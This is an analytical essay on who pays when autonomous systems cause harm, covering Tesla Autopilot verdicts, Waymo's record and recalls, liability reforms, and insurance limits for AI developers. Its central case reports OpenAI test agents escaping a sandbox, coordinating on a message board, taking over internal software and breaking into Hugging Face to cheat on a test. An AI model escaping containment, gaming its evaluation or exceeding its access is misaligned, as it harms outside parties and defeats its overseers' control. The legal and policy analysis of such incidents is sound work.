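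The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla's supporters argue that a manufacturer should not have to insure the public against reckless drivers. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) calls the punitive award baseless because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia warn that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. If the court upholds the verdict, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the loss, or about $128 million. Tesla would then owe about $170 million in total, or 1.3 times the full loss.

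The victims argue that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was. If so, the company made its customer less careful and also sold a product with too few safeguards, and a rule that held only the driver liable would leave it free to keep doing both. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside on the grounds that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

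### Companies that take the driver's place

Some companies accept more of the responsibility. Mercedes has said it is responsible for crashes its Drive Pilot system causes while driving as designed. Drivers may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Mercedes reduced its exposure by restricting the system, and the version it launched in California and Nevada worked only on certain freeways, in heavy traffic and at up to 40 mph. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops its driving system and also owns and runs its robotaxis.

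| System | Role of the person in the car | Who is likely to pay if the system causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car | Employee watches and takes over | Uber, which also answers for its employee's mistakes |
| Tesla Autopilot | Customer watches and takes over | The driver, and Tesla if victims prove a defect or misleading claims |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Customer may look away until the car asks for help | Mercedes, or the driver after failing to take over |
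| Waymo robotaxi | Passenger only | Waymo |

Waymo has no driver to blame, and in California, a company can no longer defend itself by arguing that its AI acted alone.

Waymo's safety record is good. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common.

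Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data so others could check it. It also adjusted the human figures for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. The results are weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even at the human rate, only about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's mileage.

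The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In early November, three more of its cars entered closed construction areas, and another tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the other states too.

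Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no remedy when Waymo filed it. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Federal regulators are also investigating whether an earlier software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times.

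No one was hurt in the freeway incidents, so no one could sue Waymo for an injury, but the state could act because Waymo needs its permission to operate. The ban is also costly. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), self-driving car safety expert Philip Koopman points out that robotaxis need freeways to serve airports, which account for much of the business's value. A company that accepts full liability may therefore still take risks that a regulator considers unacceptable, and the threat of losing a permit can restrain it before an accident happens.

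Waymo's cars may be safer than Tesla's for reasons other than Waymo's expectation that it will pay for its crashes. The companies also differ in their sensors, software, roads, speeds and business models. Tesla's customers share the driving, so its crash record partly reflects how people behave when a machine is helping them. Causation may also run in the other direction, with a company accepting liability because it already knows that its system is safe, just as packagers with good mortgages may have kept larger stakes to reassure buyers.

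Uber is a counterexample. Like Waymo, it ran its own cars and would have had to pay for the harm they caused, but it still switched off a working safety system and supervised its operators poorly. This comparison is also imperfect, because Uber was testing an unfinished system while Waymo runs a commercial service. Better evidence would come from a change in the law that affected only some companies, as the Bestfoods ruling did for parent companies.

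### Making each owner bear the whole loss

When two driverless cars collide, a court may have no driver whose negligence it can judge. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Shavell proposed making owners strictly liable and having them pay damages to the state instead of to each other. Owners would still choose which cars to buy, how well to maintain them and how far to travel, even though they would not control how the cars drive.

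An invented example shows why it matters who receives the damages. Suppose a collision would cost owner A $60,000 and owner B $40,000. Under ordinary strict liability, A would collect $60,000 from B and pay B $40,000. Each would therefore bear only the other's loss, $40,000 for A and $60,000 for B. Now suppose either owner could pay $800 for maintenance that lowers the chance of the collision by one percentage point. This would cut their combined expected losses by $1,000, but A would save only $400 and B only $600, so neither would pay for it.

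Under Shavell's rule, A would bear its own $60,000 loss and pay the state $40,000, while B would bear $40,000 and pay the state $60,000. Each would then face the full $100,000 and save $1,000 by paying for the maintenance. If A and B spend x and y on care, the chance of a collision is p(x, y), and their losses are a and b, then each owner minimizes its own spending plus p(x, y)(a + b). The second term is the expected loss that society wants to reduce. Each owner would also count the full loss when deciding whether to make another trip.

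The two owners together would bear $200,000 for an accident that did $100,000 of damage, an excess like the one in Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill example. Having the owners pay the state solves this, because the extra money does not go to anyone who could gain from an accident. The state could return the money through lower taxes, as long as the size of an owner's tax cut did not depend on their own accidents.

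Owners would insure against both their own losses and their payments to the state. If premiums reflected each model's safety record, buyers would have reason to prefer safer cars, and manufacturers to build them. A company like Waymo, which owns the cars it designs, would pay these costs itself.

The proposal has practical drawbacks. Victims could not collect from the other owner, so anyone without insurance would need another source of compensation. Because victims would gain nothing from reporting a crash, and two owners might agree to hide a minor one, the state would need cars to report crashes automatically. The proposal also depends on owners or their insurers being able to pay, so it does not solve the problem of judgment-proof injurers.

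### One company answers to the regulator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Before the car may legally drive itself, the government must authorize it, and the company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must register as its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. Regulators can withdraw the car's authorization, fine the company or order it to fix problems, and hiding safety information from them is a crime.

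The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control. They must still insure the car and take over when the system signals them to. If they fail to do so in time, they become responsible for the driving again. Elish's crumple zone could therefore reappear at the handover, especially if the car gives too little warning. For cars that carry only passengers, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

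When a car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer, rather than the company registered under the Act, compensates the victim under a separate law from 2018. Victims therefore do not have to work out which company's component failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If it cannot prove a defect, it bears the cost itself, and the manufacturer loses money only if higher premiums put off buyers.

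The Act would have changed less in the two American cases than its purpose suggests. Vasquez was testing a system that no one had approved for self-driving, so the immunity would not have covered her. Autopilot requires constant attention, so McGee would have remained the legal driver. The Act's most relevant rule for Tesla is its ban on marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking a car can drive itself. In 2025 the British government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

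### What a crash record can price

Liability and insurance are well suited to ordinary car crashes, because crashes happen often enough for an insurer to estimate their frequency and each one does limited damage. About 180 injury crashes give an insurer far more data than the handful of reactor accidents that nuclear insurers must rely on. Tesla can pay even the Benavides verdict, which is very large for a single crash. Much of the gap between a company's costs and society's closes when the company owns the cars, designs the software and can afford the damages.

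The same record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Software makes this problem worse, because a bad update or a successful hack could affect a whole fleet at once, while a human driver's mistake affects one car. Waymo's latest recalls covered every vehicle it had. As a rough rule, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/n. Waymo's 271 million miles are not independent trials, because cars running the same software can fail together. Treating each mile as independent would suggest that a fleet-wide disaster happens less than once every 90 million miles. If each year of driverless service is one trial instead, six years without such a disaster rule out only a yearly chance above about 39%.

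A $100 billion catastrophe would also cost about 775 times the amount the jury set for the victims' losses in the Key Largo crash.

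## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet altogether, whereas a Waymo car that hits someone is driving where the company sent it. OpenAI admitted that its agents had done the damage and could afford to pay for it. The case therefore shows what can still prevent a victim from being compensated when the injurer is known and able to pay.

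### From an internal test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks, to see the most they could do. It gave a fuller account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

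The agents escaped the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software connected to it. They then looked online for the answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might store them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents took passwords and keys to internal systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test or to a similar one.

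Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and admitted it publicly the next day. It had received several earlier warnings. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct its decisions:

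| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was reaching the internet and leaving messages for other agents, without permission | Let the work continue |
| June 27 | Agents had improvised a message board, which about 1,200 of them used | Staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the software behind the message board | Made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
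| July 19–20 | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and, on July 21, the public |
| July 23–29 | A copy of a research model was still running on July 29 | Shut the models down in stages |

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which began three days after testing resumed.

### Who might have to pay

Mistakes by parties other than OpenAI also helped the agents. The agents exploited flaws in another company's software, used passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and found further flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. By OpenAI's count, they also entered four accounts on other services along the way.

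None of these other parties is a promising defendant. To win against the software maker, Hugging Face would probably have to show that the maker should have found flaws nobody had reported. The users who exposed their passwords may have been careless, but few could pay to clean up a whole platform, and Hugging Face has little reason to sue its own customers. If a court found Hugging Face partly at fault because of its own flaws, it might reduce the award. Mondaq adds that under British and EU data law, the victim of a breach that affects personal data must usually report it within 72 hours and answer for its own security, whoever the attacker was.

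That leaves OpenAI, which, as Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, identified itself, described its decision to weaken the safeguards, and can pay. In the earlier formula, A is larger than the harm and s is probably close to 1, so OpenAI's expected liability depends mainly on q, the chance that a court would hold it liable.

Even q depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose the attack, because Hugging Face had thousands of records of it and still could not identify the attacker. The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left some test environments connected to the internet. Liability that falls only on companies that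 investigate and disclose incidents discourages them from doing either, so it works better alongside a duty to report incidents and penalties for hiding them.

### Vicarious liability without an employee

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and supervised that person carefully. Weil argues that this vicarious liability doesn't apply when an AI agent does the same thing, because it requires a wrong committed by someone else, and the law does not recognize an AI system as someone who can commit one. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, made a similar point in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). Mondaq calls the question untested in Britain.

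Legislators could change this by giving AI systems the same legal duties as people. An employer would then be liable for wrongs its agent committed while doing its job. Weil compares the agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club pays if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score on the test OpenAI had given them, so Weil thinks the company would probably have to pay.

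This rule would exclude some of the most worrying cases. If a model acquired a goal in training that its developer never intended, and did harm in pursuing it, the developer would be in the same position as the club whose bouncer had left the door. The developer would be liable when its model cheated at an assigned task, but perhaps not when the model abandoned the task to do something worse. Even the Hugging Face case is not entirely clear, because OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group.

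### Proving that OpenAI was careless

Without vicarious liability, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for OpenAI's own negligence. It would have to show what reasonable care requires when testing an advanced model, that OpenAI fell short, and that this caused the intrusion. Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's admission, expected all three to be difficult to show because nobody can yet verify that a model will behave as intended, OpenAI holds most of the evidence, and testing a model with fewer restrictions has benefits. OpenAI had also isolated the test.

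OpenAI's August account strengthens the case for negligence. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Switching off the filters was arguably necessary, because the test could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. Monitoring would not have interfered with the measurement in the same way.

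The estimate is probably too favorable to the monitors, though. OpenAI had improved them after the incident, using what it had learned about these agents' behavior. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff let the run continue after an alert. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI took two hours to stop another training run on September 20, although it had detected an escaped agent within minutes.

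The earlier warnings should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the chance of an intrusion. In an invented example, monitoring a test costs $1 million and prevents four out of five intrusions, each of which would do $20 million in harm. If the chance of an intrusion is 1%, monitoring prevents $160,000 in expected harm, and a reasonable company could skip it. If the chance is 10%, monitoring prevents $1.6 million in expected harm, and skipping it is negligent. OpenAI might defend its choice in early May by arguing that an intrusion looked unlikely. That argument would be harder to make about July 7, after agents had reached the internet and taken control of internal software.

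OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Each group may have acted reasonably on what it knew, but OpenAI decides how its teams share warnings, and it acknowledges that weak escalation contributed to the incident. As in Uber's test program, responsibility was spread across many people. That may protect individuals from blame, but the company should still have to pay.

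A court would also ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of any precedent, but later defendants could not. If he is right, the first victim has a weaker case than later victims would.

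### What anti-hacking law requires

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorization, and it lets victims sue. Weil thinks that wording, written with human intentions in mind, does not cover the incident. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers in private practice, argue that existing law may apply to a company in OpenAI's position. One part of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage, and a company might be reckless if it tells a powerful model to exploit software, turns off the safeguards and leaves the model connected to the outside world.

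But this part of the Act still requires someone to enter a computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. A Mondaq article describes the same problem in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that Parliament may need to decide whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be a crime.

Cohen and colleagues rely on two precedents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a court let a case against Porsche proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally caused damage. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for what a program does after release. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send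 its update, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents.

OpenAI's knowledge could still matter because by July 7 it knew that agents had escaped their restrictions before, and a plaintiff could argue that it chose not to ask where they might go next. No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Calo doubts that criminal charges would succeed, although a June 2026 executive order told the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to hack.

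Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they weaken a safeguard, because a company can use a documented risk assessment to rebut a charge of recklessness. The advice should encourage companies to think before they test, but it could also produce paperwork that does little to reduce risk. If the records show that a company ignored warnings, they would help its opponents in court.

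### Strict liability for tests

Weil would avoid the problem of proving fault by making developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as people already are when they use explosives or keep wild animals. These activities remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil sees the Hugging Face incident as an example of this kind of danger, because OpenAI had rules against such conduct, had trained its models to follow them and had isolated the test, yet the agents still got out.

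OpenAI's August disclosure weakens that example. If its existing monitors could have prevented the intrusion, OpenAI had not taken reasonable care, and the intrusion does not show a danger that remains despite such care. The case for strict liability then rests more on the difficulty of proving negligence. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not need to establish how a careful laboratory runs such a test, or obtain OpenAI's internal records to show what OpenAI knew.

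Strict liability would also give OpenAI a reason to consider the remaining risk when deciding how many of these tests to run. But testing also benefits people outside the company, who need to know what a model can do before its release. As with medical implants, a company that pays for all the harm from an activity but is paid for only part of the benefit may do too little of it. A developer could respond by isolating its tests better, which would be good, or by testing less, which might not be. A developer has less reason to cut testing if it is also strictly liable for harm its models do after release.

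### The defense that California removed

The California law AB 316 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main provision, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), covers lawsuits over harm that an AI system allegedly caused. A company that "developed, modified, or used" the system cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

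AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new duty. A plaintiff in a negligence case must still prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also does not treat an AI agent as an employee whose wrongs the company is automatically liable for.

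Courts may find this boundary hard to draw. OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that its agents acted on their own, but it could argue that a careful company would not have expected them to find several unknown flaws and combine them. Both arguments rely on many of the same facts. AB 316 therefore raises q mainly where a court would otherwise have accepted the agents' independence as a complete defense.

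### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said on the day of OpenAI's admission that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Ten days later he said companies should be accountable for such mistakes, but that Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being.

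ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, and for details of the attack so that others could study it. OpenAI had not committed to either request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and nothing obliged it to. It did give Hugging Face access to a program that provides security teams with its more capable cyber tools.

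Suing OpenAI might have cost Hugging Face more than it could expect to recover. Suppose, using invented figures, that the clean-up cost Hugging Face $5 million, its chance of winning was 40%, and its legal fees would be $3 million. It would expect to recover $2 million, and so to lose $1 million by suing. If OpenAI could predict that Hugging Face wouldn't sue for this reason, OpenAI's expected liability would be zero rather than $2 million.

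A lawsuit by Hugging Face would also have mostly benefited others, because a ruling on who is liable for an AI agent's actions would help every later victim, none of whom would share the legal bill. Precedent is therefore a positive externality, and private victims produce too little of it.

Business ties may also have discouraged a lawsuit. On September 3 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang, 2026). OpenAI is one of Nvidia's major customers, and Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the lease of an OpenAI data center, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for US$13 billion*. But Delangue ruled out legal action a month before Nvidia announced the purchase, and there is no direct evidence that the deal influenced the decision.

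### The lawsuits that others brought

On September 29, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had "structural reasons" for doing nothing. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the case seems to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by systems that escaped its control.

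LASST bases its case on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

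The group was not a victim of the break-in, so it must show that it suffered its own injury. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the incident. A court could find that injury too indirect and dismiss the case without deciding who is liable for the agents' actions.

LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, but no damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization, through its agents or otherwise. State law already forbids much of this, so the injunction would mainly let a judge punish a further violation as contempt of court. If agents escaped again, the parties would probably have the same argument over the word "knowingly". OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

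California filed its own case on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. A state can bring a public nuisance claim even if no direct victim complains, so such a claim is better suited than a private lawsuit to harm spread over many people. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

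The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more expensive. But an internal test earns no revenue, so the state would have to show that lax testing made money in some other way, such as by bringing products to market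 sooner.

Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its evidence, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and Montana, the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee opened their own inquiries. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight.

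Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which they accuse of harming children and giving adults dangerous medical advice. Those cases are about a product in public use, while California's November case is mainly about how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

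### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that these words make a series of management failures look like an unforeseeable accident, which helps the company prepare its defense. OpenAI loosened the safeguards, let the work continue after warnings and resumed testing on July 7. They see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They also consider it significant that OpenAI later dismissed three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes. Bonta similarly rejects "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

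The timeline supports much of this argument, but the agents' behavior also mattered. No one told them to leave the test, enter Hugging Face or work together. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some earlier forms of cheating, and that a few agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical. Investigators who looked only at management would miss these causes and some precautions that follow from them, such as rewarding models for giving up on impossible tasks. If the state's account of the September 20 episode is correct, agents could still escape after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

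Whether the agents were "rogue" therefore has little bearing on who should pay. By the economic standard, liability should fall on whoever could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI chose the training, the test and the safeguards. The agents have no money, and damages cannot deter them. Blame assigned to them falls on no one, as some of the blame did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment when a die made the unfair choice.

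Calling agents unpredictable can help the defendant in a negligence case, because it makes the harm seem harder to foresee. But arguments for strict liability use the same unpredictability as the reason to treat AI like a wild animal. If a company tells one court that its models are hard to control, another court may use that statement to justify a stricter rule.

### Which costs OpenAI bore

The incident had other costs for OpenAI. It paused part of its training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says came at "significant cost". In September it slowed its development and paused the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI has not published a figure for these costs. It says it also tightened its controls because its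 newer models were more capable, so some of the money bought precautions that it would have needed without the break-in.

The effect on OpenAI's reputation is uncertain. When OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out an "unprecedented" attack, it also advertised how capable they were. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the admission "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week to press for the quick release of its latest model. OpenAI later faced lawsuits and investigations, so the publicity was probably not all good for the company.

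Other costs fell outside the company, and a lawsuit could have moved only some of them:

| Cost | Who bore it | Could a lawsuit move it to OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and clean-up | Hugging Face | Yes, if it sued and proved its case |
| Securing accounts that the agents misused | Account owners and other online services | Unlikely, because each loss was probably too small to sue over |
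| Repairing the flawed software | The software maker | Unlikely, because the flaws were its own |
| Official investigations | Taxpayers | In part, through penalties |
| Defenses against similar agents | Companies in general | Probably not |

LASST criticizes OpenAI over the last row of the table. OpenAI and other technology companies had signed a letter urging organizations to treat cyber defense as an immediate priority, and LASST argues that OpenAI was passing on the cost of its own unsafe decisions. But organizations also need defenses against human attackers who use AI, so OpenAI's tests account for only part of the spending on cyber defense.

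Hugging Face has not published its losses, and the $100 million it requested was for future defenses, so it does not measure the damage. The break-in does not seem to have ruined the business, since Nvidia's price was almost three times Hugging Face's last disclosed valuation of $4.5 billion in 2023. But three years of growth in the AI industry could easily hide some harm.

OpenAI may well have lost more from the delays than Hugging Face lost from the intrusion. By that comparison, OpenAI had a strong reason to prevent the intrusion even without legal liability. But most of OpenAI's losses came from its own response and from public attention, and it would have avoided both if nobody had traced the intrusion to it. Those losses also didn't depend on how much Hugging Face lost. Weil notes that once the agents were out, only their narrow interest in the test answers kept them from doing something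 worse, and he would consider punitive damages for that danger. If they had attacked a hospital or a power grid, the delay to OpenAI's research might have cost about the same, while the harm to other people could have been thousands of times greater.

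## Whether AI developers and their insurers could pay for a catastrophe

OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage at Hugging Face, but some AI disasters could cost more than any developer owns. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares such disasters to Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An AI system could help someone do more damage than Katrina by attacking power grids or financial networks, or help someone release a worse virus than the one that caused the pandemic.

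### What developers own

In December 2025, Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, asked whether developers could pay a $20 billion bill, a sum Trout chose as the practical limit of commercial insurance. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups could not, although Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors.

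Anthropic has grown much larger since Trout put its annualized revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

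It also has a great deal of cash:

- It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30, according to the filing figures quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- The share offering brought in about $79.4 billion more (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).
- A private sale of shares raised another $26 billion (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

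Together these come to about $237 billion, not counting anything Anthropic has earned or spent since June. That would cover the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but only 1.5% of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

Victims could not count on all of Anthropic's money, because the company has committed nearly $900 billion to computing and cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. They could not rely on its stock market value either. Anthropic could raise money after a disaster only if investors still wanted its shares, and they might not if the disaster had exposed a dangerous flaw in its models.

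OpenAI looked weaker on Trout's figures, which are older. It had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost an estimated $5 billion, so a $20 billion bill would have been four times that year's loss. Investors nevertheless valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which is worth about $1.95 trillion. Smaller developers are still likely to be judgment-proof. Mistral and Cohere had annual revenues of about $30 million and $100 million when Trout wrote.

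Trout was surprised to conclude that insolvency is not the industry's main problem. The standard theory counts only what a firm owns today, not the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout thinks the race for market share, overconfident founders and how easily rivals can copy safety research are at least as important.

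That conclusion depends on how large the damages are. Trout chose $20 billion as an amount insurers might cover, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. No AI developer could pay $16 trillion in full, and neither could the insurance industry. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion more than they owe.

### What insurers will cover

AI developers hold the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, but the limits are low for companies of their size. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big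 obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

Lewin-Smith has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, but Anthropic gave its investors a similar warning. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company said a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover.

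Developers' existing policies would probably not cover the worst events. Trout expects them to exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a policy pays at most $5 million per claim and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes $5 million in total.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a flaw in a widely used model (aicentral, in *The coverage gap*). An insurer that covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million in reserves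 will almost always be enough. If all the businesses use one model and would only fail together, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

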